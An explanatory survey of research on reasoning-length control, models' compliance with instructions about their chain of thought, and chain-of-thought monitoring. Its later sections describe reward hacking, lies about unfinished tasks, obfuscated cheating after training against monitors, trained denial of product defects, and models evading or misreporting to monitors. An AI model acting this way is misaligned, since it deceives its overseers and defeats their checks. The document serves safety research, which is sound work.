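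Budget forcing raised accuracy on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME from 50% to 57%, a gain of two problems. The gains levelled off after "Wait" had been added six times, and too many blocked attempts to stop reasoning could send the model into repetitive loops.

When Muennighoff and colleagues told the model how many tokens it could use to think, it stayed within the limit in only 40% of test runs, because it couldn't count its tokens reliably. They also tried limiting the number of steps, but the model used longer steps when allowed few and shorter steps when allowed many, so the total length hardly changed.

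Aggarwal and Welleck instead trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model, L1, to follow a length instruction. Each training question ended with a request to think for N tokens, with N chosen at random between 100 and 4,000. If the model wrote n tokens, its reward was

r = C − 0.0003 |N − n|,

where C is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. They then trained a second version to treat N as a maximum, with the reward

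r = C × clip(α(N − n) + 0.5, 0, 1).

The clip function replaces anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 1 with 1. The table assumes that α is 0.0003 here too.

| Answer | Reward for exact length | Reward for maximum length |
|---|---|---|
| Right, with exactly N tokens | 1 | 0.5 |
| Right, 1,000 tokens under | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Right, 1,000 tokens over | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Wrong, with exactly N tokens | 0 | 0 |
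| Wrong, 1,000 tokens over | −0.3 | 0 |

The first reward encourages the model to use the full requested length even when a problem is easy. The second encourages it to finish early if it can still get the answer right.

Each doubling of L1's reasoning length raised its accuracy by roughly the same number of percentage points. On the 2025 AIME, the exact-length version scored 12.3% with 1,024 tokens and 22.5% with a longer budget. At budgets of 512 and 1,024 tokens, L1 was 20 to 25 percentage points more accurate than budget forcing, which often cuts the reasoning off mid-step.

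On mathematics problems, the average length of L1's answers was within about 3% of the requested length. This average understates the error in individual answers because those that are too long and too short cancel out. The root-mean-square error, which avoids this cancellation, was 18%. On unfamiliar material, the average error was about 21% for general reasoning and 41% for general knowledge. Further training reduced these errors but slightly lowered accuracy at large budgets.

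The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes a larger system also trained with both of L1's rewards, using budgets from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens.

### Matching effort to the problem

A fixed thinking budget is wasteful on easy problems and may be too small for hard ones. *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning* (2026) points out that a user's effort setting also can't adapt from one step of a task to the next.

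Several methods from 2026 try to adjust the effort automatically:

- *When2Think* (2026) trains a model to decide both whether to reason and for how long. It gives a bonus for short reasoning only when the answer is right, and adjusts the bonus to the estimated difficulty of the problem. This is meant to avoid what it calls the efficiency tax, the loss of accuracy on hard problems when a model thinks less.
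- *SuCo* (2026) aims for the shortest chain of thought that is still sufficient for the problem, instead of choosing from a few fixed modes.
- Adaptive stopping monitors the model's confidence and ends the reasoning when more seems unnecessary. *When Reasoning Goes Astray* (2026) contrasts this with fixed limits.

All of these depend on judging when a problem needs more thought, and models can judge this badly. In the counting task, adding distractors made models reason for longer even though the question was no harder. Confidence is also a poor signal when a model is consistently wrong, because the model may stop early with the same wrong answer every time.

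Even perfect control over the length of reasoning would not control its content. L1's rewards depend only on the final answer and the number of tokens, so, like other outcome rewards, they can reinforce unsound steps. A longer budget also gives a model more time to pursue its chosen approach, even a bad one. In the grades task, Gema and colleagues corrected the approach by adding other students' habits and grades to the prompt. With 16 such examples, Claude Opus 4 continued to rely mainly on study time at every reasoning budget.

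## Instructions about how a model should reason

L1 learned to keep its reasoning to a requested length because its training reward depended on doing so. Few models have had similar training for other properties of their reasoning, and models tested before September 2026 mostly failed to follow instructions about those properties. When a user told a model to think in capital letters or avoid a certain word, it usually reasoned as it always did.

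### Compliance in the reasoning and in the answer

*ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) paired 300 questions, from primary-school arithmetic to graduate-level science, with instructions about the reasoning. The six types of instruction were to reason only in a given language, stay under a word limit, end with an exact disclaimer, use JSON (a structured data format), write only in capitals, and use no commas. A program checked whether each chain of thought complied. In a second run, the same instructions applied to the final answer instead.

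The six models were all open and had 14 to 671 billion parameters: two sizes of OpenAI's GPT-OSS, DeepSeek-R1, a smaller model trained on R1's output, GLM-4.5-Air and Qwen3-235B. On average, they followed the instruction in 57.3% of answers but only 15.6% of chains of thought. Qwen3-235B did best on both, at 78.7% and 25.0%.

Some of this compliance was probably accidental. Each model's word limit was set at a length that 20% of its chains of thought would have met without any instruction. The requested language was one of seven, so a model that always reasoned in English would comply about one time in seven. If the six types of instruction were equally common, a model that ignored every instruction would score about 6%.

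Compliance also varied widely between types of instruction. R1 always reasoned in the requested language, and every other model did so more than 27% of the time. No model ever followed the instructions to write its reasoning in JSON or in capitals, though GPT-OSS-120B used JSON in 75% of cases when told to use it in its answer.

Every model tended to comply less in its reasoning on harder sets of questions, as measured by its accuracy. The correlation between accuracy and compliance in the reasoning was as high as 0.86 (for Qwen3-235B), but each model's correlation rests on only five sets. For Qwen3-235B, the gap between compliance in answers and in reasoning also narrowed, from 69.8 percentage points on primary-school problems to 26.2 on the AIME. Compliance in its answers therefore apparently fell even more than in its reasoning, so hard problems seem to interfere with following instructions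 in general.

Kwon and colleagues found that giving the model further turns to correct itself did not easily solve the problem. Fine-tuning GPT-OSS-20B on synthetic examples raised the share of its chains of thought that followed the instruction from 11% to 27%, so training can improve this ability, but most still did not comply.

### Reasoning can make the answer less compliant

Most users care more about whether the answer follows their instructions than whether the reasoning does. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Fails*, found that reasoning before answering can make models worse at following instructions. They used two benchmarks. IFEval has 541 prompts with simple requirements that a program can check, such as writing at least 400 words. ComplexBench has 1,150 instructions whose requirements depend on one another, so failing one can mean failing several.

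When Li and colleagues told models to reason step by step before answering, every model met a smaller share of the requirements on ComplexBench, and all but one did on IFEval. IFEval scores fell by about 5.6 percentage points on average. Llama-3-8B's score fell from 75.2% to 59.0%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fell only from 90.6% to 90.2%, which could be due to chance.

The effect was much smaller for models trained to reason. DeepSeek-R1 scored 1.9 points below the non-reasoning V3 on IFEval and 0.1 points below it on ComplexBench. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 0.4 and 0.8 points respectively when its built-in reasoning was on. R1 and V3 also differ in their other training, so reasoning may not explain even the small difference between them. The large losses came mostly from ordinary models prompted to think aloud.

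Li and colleagues read the cases in which reasoning changed the result. Reasoning helped with structure and unusual wording requirements, such as producing valid JSON or using the letter q six times. It hurt when the model's reasoning focused on planning the content and the answer broke a word limit, or when the model added a helpful explanation to an answer that was supposed to contain only a quotation.

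They also measured attention, the weight a model gives to each earlier token as it writes the next one. When models reasoned first, they gave less attention to the words stating the requirements while writing the answer. This could explain the forgotten limits, but part of the drop may be arithmetic, because attention weights add up to 1 over the whole context. If a model spread its attention evenly over a 100-token prompt, ten tokens of instructions would get 10% of it. After 900 tokens of reasoning, those ten tokens would get 1%.

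The table shows how four remedies affected the IFEval scores of five of the models. In the last two columns, either the model or a separately trained classifier decided whether the model should reason.

| Model | No reasoning | Reasoning | With corrected examples | With self-review | Model decides | Classifier decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 49.0 | 40.7 | 13.1 | 34.9 | 45.7 | 47.5 |
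| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.6 | 57.7 | 63.4 | 74.3 | 59.7 | 68.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 75.2 | 59.0 | 36.8 | 65.1 | 59.0 | 69.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.2 | 84.3 | 85.2 | 88.3 | 85.3 | 84.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5 | 79.5 | 87.4 | 87.6 | 81.9 | 84.8 |

The classifier recovered much of the loss for most models, but ten of the 13 with listed scores would have done slightly better on IFEval without any reasoning. Self-review was the only remedy that often beat answering directly, though it lowered the scores of the smallest Llama model and of many models on ComplexBench. Self-review worked better here than in the experiments on self-correction in mathematics, perhaps because counting words or looking for a forbidden comma is easier than finding a flaw in an argument.

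### The CoT-Control tests

OpenAI measures CoT controllability, the rate at which models follow instructions about their reasoning, with CoT-Control. It published this set of more than 13,000 tasks with several universities in March 2026. Each task combines an existing benchmark problem, such as a science question or a software issue, with an instruction such as using only lowercase letters or adding a given word to every sentence.

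The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that most of the models scored below 10% at following instructions about their reasoning, compared with 37.8% to 69.3% when the instructions applied to the final answer. They did not fail because they misunderstood the instructions. GPT-5.2 was told to avoid the word "XOR", used it several times, remarked that it had done so, and then used it four more times. In mathematical reasoning, by contrast, noticing an error often led to a correction.

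The highest score depends on which models are counted. OpenAI gives a range of 0.1% to 15.4% for "current" frontier models, while The Decoder gives 0.1% for DeepSeek R1 and 36.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Shivam's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet among the 13 models tested. Anthropic had released it in February 2025 and had since replaced it with Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5, which were also tested. The two maximums are compatible if OpenAI left the older model out of its range, as "current" most naturally suggests. Nobody has established why the older model scored so much higher.

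Larger open models were somewhat better than smaller ones at controlling their reasoning. Models complied less when their reasoning was longer or the task was harder. Compliance also fell more than tenfold while a 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo-3 was trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics.

Telling models that someone was monitoring their reasoning raised compliance by at most four percentage points. OpenAI also searched automatically for prompts that increased compliance, but the gains mostly disappeared on new types of instruction.

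### Possible reasons for low compliance

OpenAI said in March that it didn't know why controllability was low. One hypothesis is that training never rewarded it. When training rewards only the outcome, a model that solves the problem gets the same reward whether or not its reasoning followed an instruction about style. Developers do, however, train models to follow instructions in their final answers.

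L1's control over length fits this hypothesis, and R1 may be a similar case. DeepSeek rewarded R1 for reasoning in one language, and R1 was the only model with a perfect score on the language instruction in ReasonIF, but it never followed the instructions to write its reasoning in JSON or capitals. Both models apparently learned the kind of control that training rewarded, though the evidence for R1 is only correlational.

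A missing reward doesn't fully explain why compliance fell so far in OLMo-3. Reinforcement learning may have pushed the model towards whatever reasoning style produced right answers, and away from behaviours it wasn't using. Its reasoning may also have grown longer, as R1-Zero's did, and longer reasoning would separately lower compliance.

Instructions such as "use only lowercase letters" apply to every word, so a single slip can break them. If a model has a 0.1% chance of slipping at each word, it has a 90% chance of writing 100 words without a slip, but less than a 1% chance of writing 5,000 words without one. This probably explains some of the effect of length. Like LeCun's argument about errors, the calculation assumes that slips are independent, which is doubtful here too because GPT-5.2's slips came in a cluster.

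Another possibility is that following instructions about the reasoning interferes with solving the problem. A model that needs to write out a calculation can't freely change the text without risking the result. By the time it writes the answer, it has solved the problem and can concentrate on presentation. This would explain why compliance is lower on hard questions and higher in answers than in reasoning. It also implies that compliance should rise if a model needs to write out less of its working.

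### The rise in 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results on the science, general knowledge and expert-level questions from CoT-Control. It compares chains of thought of similar length because longer ones are harder to control.

| Model | Chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens that complied |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

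Matching the lengths matters because Astra usually writes less than Sol at the same effort setting, so an overall average would have mixed Astra's better control with the advantage of shorter reasoning. For the same reason, this table can't include earlier scores such as GPT-5.4 Thinking's 0.3%, which OpenAI measured at 10,000 characters.

The matching is imperfect, though. If Astra needs fewer tokens for a typical problem, the problems on which it writes about 1,000 tokens may be harder than the ones on which Sol writes that many. Since hard problems lower compliance, the true difference could be larger than the table shows.

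A fairly modest improvement per token could greatly change the score. If slips were independent and each chain had 1,000 tokens, the scores would imply about one slip in 245 tokens for GPT-5.5, one in 550 for Sol and one in 2,000 for Astra. The slip rate would have fallen by a factor of about eight while the score rose by a factor of 36. But models often fail by never starting to comply, so these rates are only illustrative.

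In one test problem, the models had to calculate how fast particles must travel for two-thirds of them to reach a detector, given the speed at which one-third do. They were told to alternate capital and lowercase letters throughout their reasoning. GPT-5.5 spent much of its chain of thought discussing whether to comply, then reasoned in ordinary capitalization. Sol wrote a bare calculation with few words, but still broke the rule. Astra alternated the letters from the start. All three got the right answer.

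In another example, Astra was told not to think about the question at all. It described an unrelated scene and still correctly answered a question about a historical nickname. The model could recall the answer directly, so it did not need the text to reach it. OpenAI found the increase in all three sets of questions and for all eight types of instruction it tested.

### What training changes

Astra's controllability rose especially during reinforcement learning, whereas OLMo-3's fell. OpenAI is fairly confident that it applied no significant direct reward or penalty to the content of the reasoning, and quite confident that architecture changes don't explain the difference from earlier models. At release, it was still investigating the cause.

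Pachocki and his co-authors at OpenAI followed this up in November with *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), which studies how different parts of training affect controllability and no-CoT capability. No-CoT capability is how hard a problem a model can solve without writing intermediate reasoning. They found that reinforcement learning and model-generated training data can both increase controllability. No-CoT capability improved with some changes in architecture and with lower perplexity in the base model, the model before reinforcement learning.

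Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. For a text of N tokens it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p_t),

where p_t is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came at position t. If a model gave every correct token a probability of 1/8, its perplexity would be 8. A better predictor may also have to do more work before each token. To predict the number after "17 times 24 is", for example, a model has to know or calculate 408 without writing the steps. This is a plausible reason why lower perplexity goes with better no-CoT reasoning.

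OpenAI reports that Astra can do many more tasks without written reasoning than earlier models could, including ones that require an immediate numerical answer. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that, without a chain of thought, Astra's 50% time horizon is between 8 minutes and 1 hour of human work, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because the benchmark has too few long tasks for a model this capable.

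OpenAI reports that the increases in Astra's controllability and no-CoT capability are correlated. This fits the idea that following instructions about how to reason competes with solving the problem, because a model that can solve more of the problem internally can write its reasoning in capitals, or about something else, and still reach the answer. Broader training could also have raised both independently.

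Reinforcement learning could make a model's reasoning more controllable even if controllability isn't rewarded. The same network writes the reasoning and the answer, so if training rewards answers that follow instructions, the model may also start following instructions in its reasoning. Training on model-generated data could have a similar effect through imitation. If a developer collects reasoning from an existing model and keeps examples that happened to follow instructions, the next model's training data will have a higher rate of compliance than the first model's output. The fine-tuning result in ReasonIF shows that training on examples can increase compliance, but neither mechanism has been confirmed as the cause of the rise in Astra's controllability.

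The March and November findings are compatible. The clearest fall in controllability in March came from a small model trained only on mathematics, where following instructions brought no reward and the model probably needed its written working. OpenAI trains its largest models on a much wider range of tasks, and they need written reasoning less. The effect of reinforcement learning on controllability therefore seems to depend on the model and on what the training rewards. A low score in one generation of models is weak evidence that the next will also score low.

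### Direction against evidence

Kwon and colleagues want models to follow instructions about their reasoning. Users could then read the reasoning in their own language or limit its cost, and programs could check reasoning written in a fixed format. They also expect reasoning that follows instructions to be easier to audit and less prone to reward hacking. OpenAI, by contrast, has called low controllability "a feature, not a bug". Monitoring is one of its main safeguards, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that monitoring works only if a model's reasoning and actions reveal unsafe behaviour.

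A chain of thought, however readable or neatly formatted, is evidence of how a model reached its answer only if it would have been different had the model reached the answer another way. Suppose a model takes a forbidden shortcut on 10% of tasks and mentions it in 80% of those cases. If the model doesn't mention a shortcut, the probability that it took one falls from 10% to about 2%. If it mentioned shortcuts only 10% of the time, the probability would fall only to about 9%, so reading the reasoning would be nearly useless.

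Controllability tests measure whether a model follows a user's instruction about its reasoning. A high score doesn't show that the model will hide its reasoning for its own purposes, which would require a motive as well as the ability. The Russian business publication Инк reports that in some tests from the November research, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at getting past monitors. Pachocki and his co-authors call controllability and no-CoT capability imperfect proxies, but conclude from the two together that reasoning will become harder to monitor as models become more capable.

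A model that can't rewrite its chain of thought on request may still leave out what determined its answer, so low controllability isn't enough to make its reasoning trustworthy. Anthropic found such omissions when it gave models hints.

Models may be able to gain some of the useful control without the rest. R1 followed every language instruction in ReasonIF but had the lowest score in CoT-Control, 0.1%, so learning to follow one harmless kind of instruction didn't make its reasoning controllable in general. Astra is less encouraging, because its control improved across every type of instruction at once. Developers can also let the model reason in its own way and apply the user's instructions to a separate summary, since models already follow instructions much better in their answers. The summary would be easier to read, but an overseer would still need the original reasoning to check the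 summary's accuracy.

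## Reading a model's reasoning to oversee it

Deliberation may be easier to oversee than fast reaction, even where it is harder to train or steer, because a developer can have a second model read the chain of thought and flag anything suspicious before the first model acts.

### Why hard problems force reasoning into words

Nearly all frontier language models are transformers, which pass information through a fixed stack of layers as they produce each token. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, point out that the model can return information from a late layer to an early one only by writing a token and then reading it. The text therefore serves as working memory, and a long enough chain of steps, each depending on the last, has to pass through it.

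Suppose a model has 100 layers, and each layer can do one step of a calculation where each step needs the previous result. The model can do 100 steps before it has to write a token. A calculation of 1,000 steps takes ten passes through the layers, so the model has to write at least nine tokens along the way.

Nine tokens would not explain much, and the architecture doesn't guarantee that anyone can understand them. It is a separate, empirical claim that people can usually follow a chain of thought. Models learn to write from human language and so far have mostly kept to its ordinary meanings. Korbak and colleagues also accept that a chain of thought could contain only the harmless part of a model's reasoning.

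Korbak and colleagues distinguish tasks on which a model needs to reason in writing from tasks on which it merely tends to. A model probably needs to write out its plan for a long act of sabotage, but it can falsely report having finished a job without writing any reasoning. A monitor can find that lie in the reasoning only if the model happens to write about it. Korbak and colleagues think that many of the most severe risks involve long reasoning, but they leave the question open. As people trust AI systems with more important tasks, some simple actions could do great harm too.

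Reading models' reasoning has already been useful. Models that exploited flaws in their tests have often stated their intent plainly in it, with phrases such as "Let's hack". OpenAI attributes this partly to reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer, because such training does not penalize anything in the reasoning.

Korbak and colleagues call the opportunity to monitor a model's reasoning fragile, because ordinary development could remove it. Training on outcomes alone does nothing to keep the reasoning readable, as R1-Zero's mixing of languages in its reasoning suggests. Rewards for short or inoffensive reasoning change the text directly, and rewards for pleasing answers may also change it, because the same network writes both the reasoning and the answers. New architectures could also let a model take many more steps in internal numbers without writing anything.

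### Three kinds of test

In December 2025, OpenAI published a large set of tests in *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues. The paper defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to accurately predict a particular property of a model's actions, such as whether they are harmful. This depends on the monitor as well as the chain of thought. For example, a chain of thought in French may contain all the relevant information, but a monitor that can't read French can't use it.

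The tests differ in how the experimenters know the right answer:

- Intervention tests change one thing in the prompt and measure whether the model's behaviour changes. In one, the model judges who was in the wrong in a real-life anecdote, and the prompt presents the user either as the author or as someone else. If the verdict shifts, the monitor should find signs of the reason in the text.
- Process tests use problems with only a few known routes to the right answer. One asks for the speed of a muon, a short-lived particle, that travels 1,000 metres in an average lifetime of two millionths of a second. Simple division gives a speed faster than light. A model that gets the right answer, about 86% of the speed of light, has almost certainly used relativity, and the monitor should be able to find where.
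- Outcome-property tests use tasks whose results reveal what the model did. If a coding task is impossible and the model's program passes every test anyway, the model must have cheated.

Monitorability is then the product of the true positive rate (TPR), the share of bad runs that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate (TNR), the share of good runs that it clears. Suppose a model misbehaves in 100 of 1,000 runs.

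| Monitor | Bad runs flagged, of 100 | Good runs cleared, of 900 | Accuracy | TPR × TNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly good | 80 | 855 | 93.5% | 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76 |
| Flags nothing | 0 | 900 | 90% | 0 × 1 = 0 |
| Flags everything | 100 | 0 | 10% | 1 × 0 = 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 50 | 450 | 50% | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |

The monitor that flags nothing is almost as accurate as the first one. If the next model misbehaved in only 10 runs out of 1,000, that monitor would be 99% accurate. The product of the two rates changes only if the rates do, so it can be used to compare models that misbehave more or less often.

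Intervention tests need an adjusted true positive rate (TPR), because nobody can tell which individual answers the change in the prompt caused. Suppose a model picks option D 25% of the time when it guesses among four options, and 85% of the time when it gets a hint that the answer is D. The hint accounts for at least 60 of those 85 percentage points, or about 71% of the D answers. A monitor's adjusted TPR is 1 if it reports an influence in at least that share of the D answers. If it does so in only 40%, its adjusted TPR is 0.40/(60/85), or about 0.57.

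This standard is lenient. If the model followed the hint 80% of the time and guessed the rest of the time, the hint caused 94% of the answers that matched it. A monitor could then miss a quarter of the answers the hint influenced and still get a perfect score.

### What reading the reasoning adds

Monitors that read only the chain of thought did much better than monitors that saw only the model's actions (its tool calls and final answers). Monitors that saw everything generally did best. Monitorability was mostly quite low when monitors had only actions or a short chain of thought to read.

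Monitorability also tended to rise when Guan and colleagues increased a model's reasoning effort. This lengthens the deliberation without changing the model or the task, so it is close to a fair test of how deliberation itself affects oversight, and here it made oversight easier. A developer can often replace a large model at low effort with a smaller one at high effort that does the task about as well. The smaller model is easier to monitor but costs more to run, and Guan and colleagues call this extra cost a monitorability tax.

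*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) reports consistently lower monitorability on harder tasks. A hard problem may force a model to put more of its reasoning into the text, yet the monitor may still be unable to follow the argument. The paper also reports that reinforcement learning on checkable answers can raise monitorability, but that allowing longer texts during training may reduce the gain.

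In two of OpenAI's large reinforcement learning runs, for o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max, average monitorability rose at first and then stayed roughly level, except for a dip midway through the Codex Max run. Most of these changes tracked the length of the reasoning. Two runs are too few to show that more training of this kind is safe.

Some failures were consistent with Korbak and colleagues' distinction. When models lied about tasks they couldn't complete because their tools had failed or information was missing, some chains of thought contained no sign of the lie, which was simple enough not to need planning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the least monitorable reasoning of the models tested and the highest controllability score in CoT-Control. This is consistent with a link between the two, but it is only one model. In addition, all the monitors were OpenAI models, which may read the reasoning of other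 OpenAI models more easily.

Giving a monitor more text can also mislead it. In a small number of OpenAI's training runs, wording in a model's final response fooled the monitor. Guan and colleagues suspect this wording was aimed at the model that graded the answers. They suggest combining monitors that are given different information. A monitor that catches 80% of bad runs and another that catches 50% would together catch 90% if their mistakes were independent, but only 80% if the second caught nothing the first missed.

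### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) describes an intervention test that added hints to multiple-choice questions. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time.

At these rates, reasoning that doesn't mention a hint is only weak evidence that the model didn't use it. If half of a model's answers depended on a hint, and it never mentioned one it hadn't used, an answer whose reasoning left out the hint would still have a 43% chance of depending on it for Claude and a 38% chance for R1.

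Zaman and Srivastava objected in 2026 that a hint can shape the written steps without appearing in them. A model that has seen a hint for option D might write an argument against A, B and C, and choose D because of that argument. The argument would then have helped determine the answer, even though it didn't mention the hint. So the omission doesn't show that the written reasoning had no effect on the answer.

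The objection seems right, but how much it helps depends on what the overseer wants to know. An overseer who only needs to predict the answer could do so from the argument against A, B and C, but one who wants to know whether the model is deferring to its user would be misled, because the text presents the choice as a judgement on the merits. Guan and colleagues argue that for most practical purposes a chain of thought doesn't have to report all of a model's reasoning, as long as a monitor can identify the property of interest from it. In this example, the model left out the property of interest.

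Hint tests are also limited evidence about difficult tasks. A model can copy a hinted answer without writing any reasoning, so these tests mostly measure its tendency to write reasoning down when it doesn't have to. Korbak and colleagues note that these tests don't separate that tendency from cases where the model must write its reasoning down, and that they typically cover only simple questions.

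### Penalising bad thoughts

A developer who finds a plan to cheat in a model's chain of thought may want to train the model not to write such plans. Suppose the model gets 1 point when its program passes the tests and loses 1 point whenever a monitor finds a plan to cheat. If an honest attempt passes 40% of the time and cheating always passes, honest work earns 0.4 points on average, cheating with a written plan earns 0, and cheating without one earns 1. Training would therefore favour cheating without writing down the plan, so the model would still cheat but the monitor would no longer find evidence of it in the chain of thought.

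In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI showed that training a model directly against a monitor can make its bad behaviour less legible without removing it, according to the summary in *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026).

Leaving the reasoning alone has a drawback too, because the developer can see the cheating but gives up an obvious way to train against it. Fixing the faulty tests is safer, since it removes the reward for cheating. But Korbak and colleagues warn that if developers keep using the reasoning to find and fix these flaws over many training runs, the forms of cheating that survive may be ones that don't show up in the reasoning.

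Penalising only bad answers can still make a model's reasoning harder to monitor. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* identifies two ways this can happen. A model that learns to write safe-looking answers may generalise and write safe-looking thoughts. Safe-looking thoughts may also make safe-looking answers more likely, so rewarding the answers reinforces those thoughts. Two changes to the training method gave better combinations of monitorability and task performance than ordinary training.

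The dilemma also applies to process rewards, because grading each step also rewards steps for how they look to the grader. Korbak and colleagues don't rule out such training. They say it might make models reason more safely, and they consider a small loss of monitorability acceptable if alignment improves dramatically.

### Training for informative reasoning

Anwar and colleagues try to make reasoning more informative without using feedback from a monitor. They train the model to maximise the conditional mutual information I(O; Z | X), which measures how much the chain of thought Z reduces uncertainty about the output O when the prompt X is already known.

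For each prompt x, the model writes n chains of thought, each followed by an output. The method then computes how probable each output would have been after every one of the n chains. The reward for chain z_i with output o_i is

r_i = (1/|o_i|) [log π(o_i | x, z_i) − log((1/n) Σ π(o_i | x, z_k))],

where |o_i| is the length of the output in tokens and the sum runs over all n chains. Suppose there are four chains and the output is one token long. If that token has a probability of 0.9 after its own chain and 0.1 after each of the other three, the average is 0.3 and the reward is log 3, or about 1.10. If it has a probability of 0.9 after all four, the reward is 0, because reading the chain doesn't help anyone predict the output.

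Anwar and colleagues cap the reward so that training concentrates on the least informative three-quarters of the chains. They also limit how far training can change which outputs follow from a given chain. Without that limit, a model could raise its score by giving ordinary words private meanings, which would make the text informative only to the model. An earlier paper, *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, introduced this kind of reward. It shows that monitoring requires the reasoning and output to share information, but that this is not enough, because a monitor may fail to extract that information.

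The first test of the method used GPT-OSS-120B, after it had been trained to reason more briefly. Another model scored the reasoning from 0 to 4 for legibility and for coverage (whether it contained all the reasoning needed to reach the output). *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) had proposed these two measures as a less resource-intensive substitute for full monitoring tests. On a set of science questions, the combined score fell from 3.79 to 3.48 as the reasoning got shorter. The new training recovered 56% of that loss and kept 80% of the reduction in tokens. On AIME problems, it recovered only 24% of the loss and kept 73% of the reduction.

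The second test used a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks and hide it. The last two columns below are calculated from the others and are approximate, because the figures after training are averages over several runs.

| Training | Attempts that cheat | Honest passes | Cheating caught | False alarms | Attempts that cheat undetected | TPR × TNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
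| None | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% | 85% | 0.01 |
| Information reward only | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% | 5% | 0.44 |
| Reward with the limit on changes | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% | 17% | 0.36 |

Anwar and colleagues prefer the version with the limit because it solves far more tasks honestly and raises few false alarms. The version without the limit is more monitorable by Guan and colleagues' measure, and it also leaves less cheating undetected. A developer choosing between them would have to weigh the harm of a missed case against the harm of a false alarm, and the product of the two rates doesn't account for those harms.

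Much of the improvement came from a change in behaviour. After the new training, the model replaced reasoning that led to cheating with the kind that had led to correct code even before the training. The training therefore changed what the model did as well as exposing it. This is welcome, but it makes monitorability and behaviour harder to control separately.

In the third test, GPT-OSS-120B had learned to deny product defects to customers after training on documents that described such concealment and a monitor looking for it. The new training cut denials from 55.6% to 24.5% of the conversations about defective products. The monitor caught 39.5% of the lies before the new training and 93.1% after it, so undetected lies fell from about 34% of those conversations to about 2%.

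The training helped less with models that had not been deliberately spoiled. On three safety benchmarks, it made it easier to predict from part of a 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning whether its response would be safe. On one, SORRY-Bench, a monitor's balanced accuracy (the average of its true positive and true negative rates) rose from 61.3% to 66.1%, although the model gave slightly more unsafe responses. There was also weak evidence of an increase in the share of chains of thought with at least one passage that affected the final answer. On the science questions, that share rose from 41.9% to 45.5%, well within the margin of error.

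*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) reports gains from three other training methods, including one that rewards a model according to a monitor's results. Its two measures of monitorability sometimes led to different conclusions about the same task. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that their results come from controlled experiments, and that nobody has shown that the gains would survive later training or extend to natural failures in stronger agents. Still, they show that training can increase monitorability as well as reduce it.

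### Astra and its successor

GPT-6 Astra behaved better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's tests, but it is harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra better respects security boundaries and the limits of its authority. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But its chain of thought is less likely to contain incriminating information. The system card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, reports significantly lower monitorability than Sol's across most output lengths, even for monitors with the full context. Shorter reasoning alone therefore can't explain the drop.

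The two findings are hard to separate if the system that raises the flags relies on the reasoning. Suppose Sol misbehaved on 1% of tasks and the monitor caught 80% of those cases, flagging 0.8% of tasks. Astra's rate would be 0.4% if it misbehaved half as often and the monitor still caught 80%, or if it misbehaved just as often and the monitor caught only 40%. This doubt applies less to OpenAI's tests of whether Astra obeys restrictions where they judge what the model did. Six days after release, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

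When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model sometimes succeeded. Gizmodo quotes another finding from the card: in one evaluation, just telling the model about a monitor could lead it to shorten its reasoning disproportionately. The evasion results mostly show what Astra can do when instructed, and OpenAI has no comparable evidence that it evades monitors unprompted.

OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and infers that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. But the set of such tasks is growing, because Astra can do much more than earlier models without a chain of thought, and a monitor can't read reasoning that isn't written down. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) argued that developers who want to rely on monitoring must show that a model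 can't cause a catastrophe without its chain of thought. This becomes harder to show as models get better at unwritten reasoning, a trend that Pachocki and his co-authors expect to continue as models become more capable.

In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes the November system card as reporting that OpenAI's next release, GPT-6.2 Astra, is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. The two models had similar results on most alignment tests, but GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on its own work. According to thezvi, monitors with access to both the reasoning and the actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

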